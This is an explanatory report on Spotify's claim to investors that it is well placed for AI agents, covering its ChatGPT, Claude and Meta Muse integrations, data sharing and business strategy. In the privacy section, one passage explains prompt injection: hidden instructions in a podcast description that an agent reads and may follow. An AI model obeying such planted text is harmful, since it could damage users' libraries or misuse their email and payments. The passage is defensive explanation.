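# Spotify's claim that it is well placed for AI agents

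## What Spotify told investors in October 2026

Spotify is a Swedish company that streams music, podcasts and audiobooks to 788 million people a month. On 22 October 2026, its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors that the spread of AI agents should help the company. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using other software on a person's behalf. It might plan a week of meals and order the groceries, or put together the music for a run. People who have an agent choose their music have less reason to open Spotify's app, but Söderström claims they will keep using Spotify.

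Söderström made the claim on Spotify's third-quarter earnings call, where executives present results and take analysts' questions. Yildirim (2026), in the Gizmodo article *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover*, quotes him as saying, "We think Spotify is unusually well positioned for the age of agentic AI." Söderström then said the goal was to be "the media service that you use from any agent", and spoke of "turning the growth of agents into a tailwind rather than a headwind". He added, "We're seeing really good adoption of Spotify inside these agents." EconoTimes' *Spotify Aims to Handle Music Requests Routed Through AI Assistants* (2026) quotes the goal in the same words.

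Most of this is opinion or ambition, which present facts can't confirm or refute. Only the remark about adoption describes something that has already happened, and neither Yildirim nor EconoTimes gives a figure for it.

The line under the headline of Yildirim's article, that Spotify wants to be "your favorite AI agent's favorite music platform", is Gizmodo's own wording. Gizmodo also wrote "takeover" in the headline, where Söderström spoke of an "age", and added the remark that Spotify is building for humans and agents "in equal measure". Söderström said that Spotify should be available through whichever assistant a person uses. Calling it an agent's favourite implies a bigger claim, that agents left to themselves would choose Spotify over Apple Music or YouTube Music, and he doesn't make that claim in the quoted words.

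The most significant reason Söderström gave, in Yildirim's account, is that agents can become another way into Spotify while the company keeps its direct relationship with the listener: the account, the payment, the listening history and the choice of what plays. EconoTimes reports that he also said people are glad to have AI do the everyday tasks they would rather avoid, but want to experience entertainment themselves.

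In October, Söderström reminded investors that in February he had spoken of building "the world's first truly intelligent agentic media platform", and he allowed that this may have sounded abstract. (Complete Music Update's *Spotify Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the phrase as "the world's most intelligent, agentic media platform".) In February he described a Spotify that listeners could talk to, and his examples were features of Spotify's own app. AI DJ plays a personal mix with spoken commentary and takes spoken or typed requests. Prompted Playlist builds a playlist from a user's written description and listening history. His prepared remarks did not mention other companies' assistants as a route to Spotify, although an integration with ChatGPT already existed. In October he explained that he had meant "an intelligent media service encapsulated as an agent", which people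 could use in Spotify's app or through another agent. He may well have had both in mind all along, but investors heard much more in October about using Spotify through other agents.

It is also a forecast, and it comes from a company with a great deal to gain if investors believe it. Spotify's head of investor relations, Bryan Goldberg, opened the February call with a "safe harbor" notice, which says that statements about the future rest on current expectations and that actual results could differ materially. Such a notice gives a company some protection under American securities law if its predictions turn out wrong. Goldberg read it again two calls later, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Spotify Technology SA Earnings Call* (2026). Söderström's sentence about the age of agentic AI calls for the same caution.

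### What an AI agent is

Most current agents, like chatbots, are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to interpret a request and compose a reply. If someone asks a chatbot for running music, it writes back a list of songs, which the person then has to look up and add to a playlist one at a time. An agent can send the request to a music service, check what comes back, correct it if it doesn't fit, and save the result to the person's account. The distinction is not sharp, since ChatGPT began as a chatbot but does an agent's work once its user connects it to other software.

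Older voice assistants, such as the early versions of Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, could also play a song or set a timer on command, but they did so by matching the spoken words to a list of actions that engineers had prepared. They could play a particular band, but if a listener asked for songs they used to love, only faster and in an order that suits a ten-kilometre run, no prepared action matched, and the assistant would fail or play something with a similar title. An agent can break the same request into steps that nobody scripted.

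Söderström's example on the October call was similar. EconoTimes describes a running mix that draws on a listener's favourites going back to 2008. Spotify could change the speed of the tracks, group them by musical key and beats per minute, and match the playlist to the runner's cadence, which is how often their feet hit the ground. Besides understanding the request, Spotify would have to perform at least four separate operations, and finding the favourites requires a record of the person's listening back to 2008.

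For investors, the important part of Söderström's example is that Spotify's systems choose the songs and play them. In his account, the outside assistant, meaning an AI assistant or agent that another company runs, only passes on the request. Yildirim reports that Spotify has built its own agent to communicate with outside ones, so a single request can involve two companies' agents. This is what he means by a media service "encapsulated as an agent". Spotify already has such integrations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Muse.

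His other examples went beyond music. An assistant could recap an audiobook up to the point where the listener stopped, or turn a topic from a conversation into a personal podcast. Yildirim mentions a student who has an assistant summarise class notes before an exam. For these personal podcasts, the outside assistant makes the episode and sends it to Spotify, which stores it privately in the user's library and plays it. Söderström wants to expand this use, which helps explain why he said "media service" and not "music service".

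### How Spotify works as a business

Spotify owns almost none of the music it streams. It licenses recordings and songs from labels, publishers and distributors, and pays them out of what it earns. The other co-chief executive, Alex Norström, said on the February call that these payments came to more than $11 billion for 2025 and nearly $70 billion since the company began. The catalogue has few gaps, but little of it is exclusive. The investment research firm Morningstar notes in its company profile, *Spotify Technology SA*, that the library includes music from all the major labels and that the podcasts are typically free to hear on other platforms as well. The large rival services license much the same songs, so a listener who prefers Spotify does so because of the app, the playlists built up over years, the price, or the quality of its recommendations.

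Spotify has a free tier with advertising and paid monthly plans called Premium. Their catalogues are similar, but free users have less control over what plays and when. At the end of September 2026, Spotify had 788 million monthly active users, 11% more than a year earlier, and 306 million Premium subscribers, 9% more, according to *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* (Cobb, 2026). Monthly active users are people who used Spotify at least once in the month, whether they pay or not.

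*Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026) reports 499 million free-tier users. Free-tier users and subscribers add up to 805 million, which is more than the total number of monthly active users. This is probably because subscribers are counted for as long as their plan runs, while monthly active users must have listened during the month.

Premium plans supplied about 90% of revenue in the third quarter, and Morningstar attributes to them nearly all of the gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of the service, mainly music royalties. The free tier is therefore valuable largely because it turns listeners into subscribers. On the second-quarter call, Norström said that Spotify was deliberately adding "friction" to the free service in some emerging markets, partly by adjusting the amount of advertising, to push more people towards paying. He expected this to slow user growth for a while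 but thought it worthwhile. The share of users who pay could still rise. In Sweden, Spotify's oldest market, half of users pay, according to Cobb, compared with fewer than two in five worldwide.

Spotify believes it keeps users largely because of its recommender, the system that predicts which tracks, podcasts or books each person will want. The recommender uses the listening history, Spotify's record of what each user has played, skipped, saved and returned to. Daniel Ek, who founded the company and handed over as chief executive before the February call, traced this side of the business to 2014, when Spotify bought the Echo Nest, a machine-learning company, and most people did not see why a streaming service would need one. The current recommender includes the Large Taste Model, an AI model of listeners' tastes that learns from activity on the platform. Norström said on the second-quarter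 call that many investors ask about this model. In February, he had explained the commercial logic that people who find more to listen to come back on more days of the month and so keep their subscriptions. Investors track this through churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period.

Ek also described a similar earlier decision. When Spotify entered the American market in 2011, the big technology companies were each building closed systems for audio, and the usual advice was to choose one and work only within it. Spotify set out to work on all of them. By Ek's count, it now plays on more than 2,000 devices from over 200 brands, including products from Apple, Google and Amazon, which run competing music services. Making Spotify available from any agent applies the same policy to a new kind of device. The comparison is limited because an assistant, unlike a loudspeaker, can suggest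 songs.

### Why investors were asking

Investors had been thinking about AI for most of the year. In February, Söderström said he expected a lot of questions about it. The first came from Jessica Reif Ehrlich of Bank of America, who told him that the market was "acutely focused on AI and its impact on current business models". Investors were most worried about companies that sell business software by subscription. Söderström called the worry about those companies reasonable but argued that consumer media was different.

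Some of the concern about Spotify was unrelated to agents. *Spotify forecasts fourth-quarter profit above estimates on AI bets*, a Reuters report carried by KSL on the morning of the October call, says that investors were watching whether the company could stay profitable while it spent on AI. It also mentions competition from Suno and Udio, services that generate new songs on request. Listeners who make music with Suno have replaced some of what Spotify plays, while those who ask ChatGPT for a playlist still want the same recordings and have changed only where they ask for them.

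The worry behind Söderström's statement is that a service may lose its direct relationship with people if they see and talk to an AI agent instead. Another company would then learn what the listener wants, and could come to decide which service supplies it.

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agents from shopping on its site, and Yildirim lists data privacy and security among Amazon's stated reasons. Spotify instead signed a partnership with Meta for the same agents in September 2026. Söderström told investors that Spotify would not give its listener data to the agents it allows on its service, and that Spotify's own systems would still decide what to play.

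## How a request passes from an AI assistant to Spotify, and what each side learns

Spotify announced its integration with ChatGPT on 6 October 2025, with Claude on 23 April 2026 and with Muse on 23 September 2026. In all three, a user links a Spotify account to the assistant, asks for something to listen to, and gets Spotify's answer in the conversation. This makes Söderström's promise about listener data harder to keep than it sounds, because Spotify's answer usually reveals something about the listener and appears in another company's software.

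### The three integrations

The ChatGPT integration was the simplest at first. Spotify said at its announcement that users could ask for particular songs, albums or podcast episodes, or for suggestions to suit a mood or topic. To hear a track, they tapped it, which opened the Spotify app. Both free users and Premium subscribers could connect. Free users got existing Spotify playlists, such as Discover Weekly and New Music Friday, while for Premium subscribers Spotify would turn a detailed description into a new personal selection.

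Spotify's ChatGPT integration launched in English in 145 countries. The first release left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). Spotify extended the integration to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the whole EU on 17 December 2025. On 23 March 2026 it added five languages and let people hear previews and full podcast episodes through ChatGPT without logging in.

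With Claude, users can do more without leaving the conversation. According to Spotify's announcement, they can preview a recommendation, save it, play it in Claude or open it in the Spotify app. Claude also works with Spotify Connect, which moves playback between devices, so users can see which speaker is playing and switch to another. Free Spotify users get recommendations based on their taste and listening history, but only Premium subscribers can describe a mood and get a playlist made for it. Spotify released the integration worldwide on Claude's free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans.

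Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as an agent designed to be more proactive than a chatbot and to keep working for longer. It can play music, podcasts and audiobooks, save tracks, and build or edit playlists. It can also act at a set time, using information from the user's other accounts. In Spotify's own example, reported in Keverenge's *Spotify just gave Meta Muse the keys to your music* (2026), the user has a road trip in their calendar, and Muse builds a playlist around the destination and schedules it to start when they leave. The Hungarian technology site PCW Plus adds, in *Már a Spotifyt is kezeli a Meta Muse, ha elég bátor valaki*, that Muse can play through a connected speaker and resume a half-finished podcast without the user having to find the episode.

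Neither Keverenge nor PCW Plus distinguishes between free and Premium users of the Muse integration. According to PCW Plus, Muse was available only in the United States, Canada and Mexico in late September. It reached Britain on 24 November, according to *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026). That article mentions support for local retailers and travel services there but leaves open whether British users can connect Spotify.

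### How the assistant and Spotify communicate

ChatGPT's apps, including Spotify's, are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's rival Anthropic developed it. Without a standard, Spotify would have to write a separate connection for every assistant, and supporting "any agent" would take a great deal of work.

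Under MCP, a service gives the assistant a list of tools. Each tool is an operation the model may request, with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model reads the list together with the user's message, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The assistant's software sends this request to the service's server, which carries it out and returns a result. The model can then use the result in its reply, or in a second request if the first didn't return what it needed. The model receives only what the tools return and never searches Spotify's databases itself.

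Anthropic's *Spotify*, the page from which users add the integration to Claude, lists six tools: search, create_playlist, fetch_tracks, get_currently_playing, and one each for adding items to the library and removing them. The page doesn't mention MCP in connection with Spotify, but a list of tools is what an MCP server provides and Anthropic invented the protocol, so Claude's integration almost certainly uses it too. There is no such evidence for Muse. Keverenge mentions only Meta's "connectors", which could run on MCP or on something of Meta's own.

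### Following the running mix

Suppose a Premium subscriber asks ChatGPT for Söderström's running mix, which groups favourites since 2008 by key and tempo and matches them to the runner's cadence. The subscriber has never used Spotify in ChatGPT before.

The runner can bring up the Spotify app by starting a message with the word "Spotify", and ChatGPT can also suggest an app itself when it seems relevant. ChatGPT then asks the runner to connect an account, and OpenAI says this prompt explains what data the app's developer may receive. Once the runner has signed in to Spotify, Spotify's permissions determine what ChatGPT can reach in the account, and ChatGPT's permissions determine when it may read from the account or act in it. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing ChatGPT's permissions does not alter what Spotify has granted.

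ChatGPT next turns the runner's words into a request. It can add details the runner may have mentioned earlier in the conversation, such as a ten-kilometre route and a cadence of 170 steps a minute. Spotify receives the request and the identity of the linked account.

Spotify's own agent then takes over to "do the reasoning over everything we know about you", according to Söderström, whom Yildirim quotes. Spotify's announcements don't explain how it does this for outside requests, but the process is probably similar to Prompted Playlist. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* describes a large language model that assembles the playlist from years of listening data and a chatbot's general knowledge. For the running mix, Spotify would find the favourites in the listening history and would need each recording's tempo and key to put them in order.

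The selection appears in the conversation, and the runner taps a track to play it in Spotify. In Claude, the music could start in the conversation itself. Muse could start the playlist at seven the next morning, when the run begins.

Much of this was already possible when Söderström spoke. A Premium subscriber could get a personal running playlist through ChatGPT or Claude, and Muse users could schedule one. But EconoTimes reports the refinements as things Spotify "could" do, and Spotify's announcements for ChatGPT and Claude mention none of them. Grouping songs by key and tempo may need nothing new, since it only changes the order of a playlist.

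Matching the runner's cadence is harder. A runner taking 170 steps a minute can keep time with a song at 170 beats per minute, or with one at 85 by taking two steps to each beat. A favourite at 160 fits only if Spotify plays it about 6% faster, which changes how the recording sounds. None of the six Claude tools has a name that suggests it can change a song's speed. To keep matching a runner who slows down on a hill, Spotify would also need live readings from a watch or phone.

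The tools also allow a different division of labour from the one Söderström described. A user could ask Claude to name twenty good running songs from its own knowledge, then have it find each one with the search tool. Spotify chooses the music when it is asked for a recommendation, but here Claude would choose it and Spotify would only look it up. Whether Claude could then save its list as a playlist depends on what create_playlist accepts, which Anthropic's page doesn't specify. Muse already seems to allow this, since PCW Plus says that users can have it add newly discovered songs to a playlist.

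### Podcasts that an agent makes

For Personal Podcasts, which the user's agent makes, Spotify gives up the choosing altogether.

MacRumors' *Spotify Now Plays Personal Podcasts Generated by Your AI Agent* (2026) reported the first version in May. That version relies on Save to Spotify, a command-line tool, which is a program run by typing commands. Most people find such tools awkward, but an agent can type the commands itself. In its announcement, Spotify named OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as desktop agents that work with the tool. The user installs it from the code-sharing site GitHub and signs in to Spotify through a browser. They then describe the episode they want, such as a briefing on the day's meetings, and ask the agent to save it. The agent returns a link, and the episode appears in the user's library, where nobody else can find it. Spotify opened the test version to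 "eligible" free and Premium users around the world, with usage limits.

Muse has since made this easier. According to Keverenge, it can create Personal Podcasts from a user's notes and briefings once the accounts are connected.

Gadget Hacks raised several questions that Spotify's announcement had left open, including which company's system generates the audio. Spotify writes that "your agent" generates the briefing, which suggests that the outside agent does, but it gives no technical detail. Gadget Hacks also asked what access the agent needs to calendars and files, and whether Spotify keeps any of the source material or only the finished recording. That last question may matter less than it appears to, because a spoken briefing on someone's day contains their appointments, and Spotify has to hold the recording to play it on all their devices. Spotify calls the episode private to the user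 but does not say whether its own systems may analyse it.

Söderström's idea of an audiobook recap that stops where the listener stopped is a harder test of his promise about data. If Spotify writes the recap, it can use the listener's place in the book without sharing it. If the outside assistant writes it, as happens with Personal Podcasts, Spotify or the listener has to tell the assistant where the listener stopped, which is listening data.

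Spotify has also built an agent that works without an outside assistant. Studio by Spotify Labs can connect to a user's calendar, inbox and notes, and Spotify suggests asking it for a daily audio guide to a road trip through Italy, based on the user's bookings. It can also draft emails and browse the web, according to Spotify's product page. Using Studio this way keeps OpenAI and Meta out of the exchange, but it lets Spotify read the user's email.

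### What Spotify learns

Söderström told investors that Spotify learns about its listeners from requests sent by outside assistants: "we know things that we wouldn't have known otherwise about your interests". He called this "a positive data loop for Spotify rather than the other way around". The idea is that Spotify learns more about the listener from each request, which improves its recommendations, and better recommendations give people a reason to keep sending requests.

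A request made through ChatGPT may tell Spotify more than a search in its own app. Someone who searches Spotify for "running" tells it very little, but they may have told ChatGPT that they are training for a first marathon after an injury and get bored at the halfway point. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT may share relevant parts of a conversation with a connected app. It may also share relevant memories if the user has switched on Memory, the feature that carries facts from one conversation to the next. An app may also receive the user's IP address, device details, language settings and approximate location, but a precise location requires the user's consent. These rules cover ChatGPT apps in general, and OpenAI adds that not every app receives the same information.

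OpenAI also requires developers to collect only the minimum data they need. Spotify's co-chief executive presents the extra knowledge as a benefit to shareholders, which fits awkwardly with that rule. But the rule doesn't forbid what he described, because Spotify needs the request to answer it. Spotify's own privacy policy covers what it does with the request afterwards, as OpenAI tells users.

The loop has two weaknesses. Spotify can add a request to someone's listening history only if it knows who is asking, and since March 2026 people have been able to hear previews and podcasts through ChatGPT without logging in. The outside assistant also controls how much information Spotify receives. If ChatGPT reduces the marathon story to "upbeat running mix, 170 beats per minute", Spotify gets only that description, while OpenAI has the whole story. Spotify still learns more than if the runner had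 never asked, but it probably has less information about the reason for the request than the assistant has.

### What the assistant learns

Söderström's promise about listener data is consistent with everything the companies have published if it means that Spotify doesn't hand over anyone's full listening history. But Spotify's own examples show that partners learn something about what people listen to, so the promise is wrong if it means that they learn nothing.

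In its ChatGPT announcement, Spotify suggested asking for "a playlist featuring all the Latin artists in your heavy rotation". A correct answer reveals which Latin artists the user plays often. The running mix similarly reveals forty of the runner's favourites since 2008, picked from eighteen years of listening data. Claude's get_currently_playing tool, judging by its name, reports what the user is listening to. When Muse resumes a half-finished podcast, Meta's software probably receives at least the identity of that podcast.

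Spotify may limit what the model sees. OpenAI lets developers design their own display within the chat, so Spotify might show the user a playlist while sending the model only a short confirmation. Neither company says whether Spotify does this. Even if it does, a user who wants to change the third song will probably name it to the model.

A playlist still contains much less information than the listening history. It doesn't show how often the person played each track, what they skipped, or which songs Spotify considered and rejected. Many playlists also mix favourites with songs the listener has never heard, and the assistant can't easily tell which are which. The assistant therefore learns little from one request for new music, but it would learn a lot more from a year of requests and the user's complaints and corrections. It would also have information about what the person was doing at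 the time. For example, Muse may have access to a calendar entry showing that the music was for a funeral.

Other companies have been cautious about this too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported, based on interviews with app makers, that partner companies had limited what their ChatGPT apps can do.

The assistant's rules determine what happens to the playlist next. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from an app to answer questions and suggest prompts, and can form new memories from it where settings permit. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on eligible conversations if the user has left that setting on, although restrictions on some apps keep their information out. OpenAI doesn't say in its general guidance whether Spotify is one of those apps. Spotify has promised not to share music, podcasts or other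 audio and video with OpenAI or Anthropic for training, which protects artists and podcasters. It doesn't make the same promise about listeners' data in either the ChatGPT or the Claude announcement, so the assurance about that data comes from what Söderström told investors.

Disconnecting Spotify stops ChatGPT from reaching the account again, but OpenAI warns that old chats and saved memories stay until the user deletes them separately. Spotify's developer policy is stricter, requiring developers to delete a user's data and stop processing it when that user disconnects. If the policy bound OpenAI, a ChatGPT memory of a disconnected user's favourite bands would appear to breach it. But the policy may well not apply, because Spotify wrote it for people who build applications on its platform, whereas in ChatGPT Spotify is the developer and OpenAI owns the platform. The two companies presumably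 have a contract that covers this, but they haven't published it.

### Privacy and security objections

The broadest objection applies to all linked accounts. In an article on ChatGPT's app store, Tech Brew (2026) wrote that connecting services makes the chatbot more useful but gives both OpenAI and the connected companies even more of a person's data. Spotify answers that the connection is optional and that users can end it at any time. That is true, but it is a weak answer to someone who wants the convenience and objects to the terms.

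The worry is greater with Muse because it can access so much other data. Keverenge lists connections to Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, the exercise company Peloton and Plaid, which links bank accounts to other software. Yildirim writes that such connections help AI companies keep "reportedly very detailed files on users", and links to an earlier Gizmodo report that Muse collects information on everyone in a user's life. A running playlist is not very sensitive compared with email and bank records, but podcasts can be, because a person who listens to a series about divorce, a particular illness or leaving a religion may not have told anyone about it.

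Yildirim also links to a Gizmodo report that Meta had patched a major "zero-day" vulnerability in Muse. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known, sometimes to attackers, before the software's maker has a fix. Yildirim doesn't describe the flaw or connect it with Spotify, but an attacker who takes control of an agent may be able to use every account the agent can use.

Meta had described its precautions when it launched Muse, before either report. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer within Meta's cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse isn't doing anything online that the user hasn't approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Both measures are sensible protection against intruders and mistakes by the agent, but they do much less about the files, because the information in them comes from accounts that users chose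 to connect.

Anthropic is blunter, telling users on its page for the Spotify integration to add connectors only from developers they trust, because it can't verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same. The content the tools return is also a risk. Anyone can publish a podcast and write its description, and an agent that searches for podcasts will read it. If the description contains hidden instructions, the agent might follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. The worst result is probably a damaged music library if the assistant is connected only to Spotify, but an agent that can also send email or make payments could do far more harm.

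Eligible Premium subscribers can avoid most of this by using the conversational assistant that Spotify has added to its own app. They can ask it for artists they haven't heard before, narrow the choice to recent songs, or look back over their listening history. OpenAI and Meta take no part in the conversation, but the runner has to open the app and explain about the marathon again.

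## The case that agents will help Spotify

Spotify lets outside assistants use its service, whereas Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site. Söderström thinks Spotify gains more by letting them in. He and his colleagues have given three reasons: people want to do their own listening, AI companies haven't found a new way to charge for entertainment, and Spotify has done well before by being available on other companies' products.

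### People want to do their own listening

An agent can order groceries for its user, but it can't listen to an album for them. Yildirim describes Spotify as betting that people will still want to enjoy music themselves, even if AI assistants increasingly decide what they hear.

An agent can take business away from a store, because someone whose agent does the shopping may never see the pages where the store would have shown them ads and suggested other purchases. But when Muse starts a playlist, its part is over in seconds, and Spotify then plays music to the listener for an hour. During that hour, Spotify can still play ads to free users and record which songs people skip. Agents might also increase total listening, since a runner whose playlist starts by itself at seven might otherwise have run in silence.

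But people who want to hear music often find choosing it a chore. They have long been happy to leave the choice to somebody else, which is why Spotify's recommender is so valuable. If they are willing to let Spotify choose, they may also let ChatGPT do it.

Background listening is the hardest case for Söderström's argument. In an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Gustav Soderstrom*, he said that some people use music to escape, and others use it to concentrate on what they are already doing, as "a tool to tune the brain". Bleasdale (2026) gives an extreme example in *The Dehumanising Effect of Digital Media*. He expects his Spotify list of the year to be almost entirely brown noise, a low rumble that helps him sleep, and he often doesn't know the names of musicians he has found recently. He is only one listener, but someone who wants brown noise to sleep to has little reason to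 care which company picked the recording.

That indifference could help or hurt Spotify. People rarely switch services over something they barely notice, and an agent can easily schedule sleep sounds or music for work, which add up to many hours of listening. But if the agent started getting those sounds from somewhere else, the same people would probably not object.

Other listeners care a lot about what they play. Dazed's *We are entering the age of intentional music listening* (2026) describes a small but growing subculture of fans who limit their choices in response to the flood of new releases. Hypebot's *The Music Industry's Personalization Paradox* (2026), an article by the research firm MIDiA, argues that algorithms have made music easier to discover but have weakened fandom and people's sense that the music is theirs. Such fans are the best examples of people who want to experience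 entertainment for themselves. They are also the least likely to ask an agent for a playlist, and some of them would rather not have Spotify's recommendations either. Söderström's argument is therefore most convincing for the people agents will affect least. It gives good reason to think that everyone else will keep streaming music, but not that they will stream it from Spotify.

### AI companies charge for their products as Spotify does

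On the February call, Söderström said that "new technology is seldom disruptive on its own". He argued that serious disruption comes when a technology makes a new "asymmetric" business model possible, and his examples were Uber against taxis and Spotify against music downloads. He didn't define "asymmetric", but the Spotify example suggests he meant a model that existing companies can't match without destroying their own sales. Download shops such as Apple's iTunes sold songs and albums individually, while Spotify offered the whole catalogue for a monthly fee.

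He therefore found the worry about business software reasonable. Many software makers charge for each employee who uses the product, so if agents take over the work, customers will need fewer subscriptions and may prefer to pay for results. He expected no such change in consumer media. AI companies charge consumers a subscription and increasingly sell advertising, and Spotify already does both.

The rule that disruption needs a new business model has exceptions. Nokia and Apple both made their money by selling phones, and the iPhone still ruined Nokia's phone business. Arguably, though, the App Store, which opened a year after the iPhone, was the new business model. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports that Söderström himself compared AI to the arrival of the iPhone and the App Store, and called the opportunity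 as big or possibly bigger. He was thinking of Spotify, which took advantage of smartphones while others waited, but the same change ruined companies that had been as confident as Spotify is now.

Spotify and the AI companies both sell subscriptions, which also makes it easier for the AI companies to compete with Spotify. OpenAI, for example, could include unlimited music in the price of a ChatGPT subscription. Customers would still pay a monthly fee, so in that sense the offer would not be new. Amazon has included music in its Prime membership for years, and Spotify has still grown.

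But such a bundle could well count as a new model by Söderström's standard. About two thirds of Spotify's revenue goes to direct costs, mainly royalties, and it has to make its profit from the rest. A company that makes its profit from an assistant could sell the music at cost, or at a loss, to keep people subscribed. Spotify couldn't match the price without giving up most of its income. Spotify once put download shops in much the same position.

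The main protection against this is that music is expensive to give away. A software company can add a feature for millions of users at little extra cost, but record labels would expect payment for all the music those users played. A bundle would therefore have to win or keep a lot of subscribers to justify its cost.

On the April call, analyst William Packer asked what would protect Spotify from several threats, including big platforms that offer AI music services free. His question was about AI music, but a bundle of the usual catalogue would also put pressure on Spotify's price. Söderström replied that taste is hard to copy because "it's not a fact, it's an opinion". If he is right, Spotify can offer better recommendations than a free rival. But in Music Business Worldwide's account, he didn't address whether people would pay a monthly fee for better recommendations.

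Söderström has sounded less certain elsewhere. CEOInterviews' *Gustav Söderström on AI disruption* quotes him telling the podcaster David Senra that he lies awake over what AI will ultimately mean, and that he is "pretty sure that media habits are going to change". He also said that a new technology usually causes havoc, and a new business model emerges some time later. If AI follows that pattern, the lack of a new model in February 2026 may only mean that it hadn't arrived yet.

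### Spotify has gained from being available everywhere

Ek's main example of availability on the February call was Spotify Connect, which lets a person control Spotify on one device while another plays the sound. A listener can start a song on a phone and finish it on a television. A speaker using Connect gets the music from Spotify over the internet, not from the phone as an ordinary Bluetooth speaker does, so the music doesn't stop when the phone's owner takes a call or leaves the house.

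Ek described Connect, which Spotify began building in 2011, as a choice of "ubiquity over control". The 2,000 devices he counted include cars, televisions and games consoles as well as speakers. Their makers had good reason to cooperate, since a speaker is easier to sell if it plays the service people already use. In return, Spotify reached people where they couldn't conveniently use a phone.

Söderström presented Connect as one of several changes that had helped Spotify. He told investors that cheap broadband had made Spotify possible, and that the company had then grown faster with smartphones, personalised recommendations and the connected home. This is a fair description of a company that adapts well, but it is weak evidence about agents, because any company that has lasted twenty years can list changes it survived. He also gave no growth rates, and streaming as a whole was growing during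 most of those years, so it is hard to know how much Connect contributed to Spotify's growth.

A newer part of the same strategy is closer to what Spotify is doing with agents. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify leadership talk price hikes, the company’s ‘ubiquity strategy’ and more* describes a deal to put video podcasts from Spotify Studios and The Ringer on Netflix from early 2026. Netflix, like ChatGPT, has its own relationship with its users and decides what to suggest to them. But Spotify owns those podcasts, so Netflix had to get them from Spotify, whereas an assistant can get a famous album from several services.

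The comparison between agents and loudspeakers has a similar weakness. An ordinary loudspeaker plays whatever the listener sends to it, but a smart speaker can direct the listener to a rival. If someone asks an Amazon Echo for some jazz without naming a service, Amazon's software picks Amazon Music unless the owner has changed the setting. Spotify once tried to get around this problem with a wake word, the phrase that makes a device start listening. TechRadar's *Spotify is getting its own wake word* explains that people could say "Hey, Spotify" to a phone or smart speaker and then ask for an artist, album or song.

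An agent can pick both the songs and the service. For now, though, the integrations with ChatGPT, Claude and Muse resemble loudspeakers in that users link Spotify themselves, mostly because they already listen there, and can ask for it by name. The resemblance ends when a user has linked two music services, or none, and asks for music without naming one. The company behind the assistant then sets the rules for which service to use, and it may prefer one that it owns or one that pays to be chosen.

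Spotify would probably do worse by staying away from agents. At its investor day in May 2026, Rene Volker, the head of live events, said that "every streaming service has the same music", according to Spotify's recap (2026). Volker was explaining why Spotify would begin to reserve concert tickets for its most dedicated subscribers, but having the same music as its competitors also makes it hard for Spotify to copy Amazon. If Spotify left ChatGPT, people who asked for a playlist there could get the same songs from a competitor. This is the best argument for being available from any agent, because it holds even if agents weaken Spotify somewhat.

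### How the plan developed

Spotify was building features that people could talk to long before Söderström told investors about other companies' agents. He said in February that the company foresaw in 2021 that AI would learn to speak like a person, and that it bought Sonantic, a maker of artificial voices, in 2022. Spotify released AI DJ in 2023.

AI DJ is meant to work like a radio presenter who knows the listener. Söderström told Big Think that its commentary helps people who have grown bored with their own taste. If the voice explains that an unfamiliar song is popular in the United States, the listener has some idea why it is playing. According to TweakTown's *Spotify's AI DJ adds voice features*, Spotify later let Premium users in more than 60 markets hold down a button and ask aloud for a genre or mood. An upgrade in October 2025 made it possible to do this silently in places such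 as libraries, according to IBTimes UK's *Spotify Unveils Two Game-Changing Features*.

Spotify first tested Prompted Playlist with Premium listeners in New Zealand, starting on 11 December 2025. In Spotify's *Introducing Prompted Playlist, where your words bring your playlist to life*, Söderström suggested that listeners ask for music from their top artists of the last five years, then add a rule, such as including only lesser-known songs they haven't heard. The feature also uses current information from the internet, so a request can mention this year's films. Spotify updates the playlist as the person's listening changes. On the February call, Söderström called AI DJ the chat interface to Spotify and Prompted Playlist its "deep research mode".

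He also said that a listener could now ask for the first track they ever played on Spotify, or for early favourites that were popular at the time. A year before, he said, only a very senior developer at Spotify could have answered such questions. He contrasted such an "agentic media platform" with the passive experience that most media services offer.

In March he said Spotify needed it because people have grown used to the intelligence of ChatGPT and Claude, which makes older media services harder to put up with, according to TBPN Digest's *Spotify co-CEO on AI music licensing, the live ticketing opportunity* (2026). By then Spotify had added a taste profile, which shows users in plain English how Spotify understands their taste and lets them correct it. A user can write, for example, that they want classical music on the home page every day. In this account, outside assistants matter mainly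 because they raise people's expectations of Spotify's own app.

At the investor day in May, Söderström said that Spotify had first given people access to music, had then personalised it, and was now moving to "generation", in which AI would, on request, put together or create what a person hears. He also said that Spotify's advantage would come from applying general AI to the Large Taste Model rather than from building the most advanced language models. Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* likewise reports a plan built on taste and on interactive features in place of passive listening. Spotify's shares rose 13% that day, but investors had also just heard about a deal with Universal Music, concert tickets and new profit targets, so the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of agents.

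In May, Maya Prohovnik, who runs podcast products, said that many people were making audio with their own agents and saving it to Spotify, and that Spotify would soon make it easier to create such audio directly in its app. The company also announced running sessions for which a user could ask for a playlist at a particular tempo and pace. Söderström's running mix from October is very similar, except that the runner asks for it through another company's assistant.

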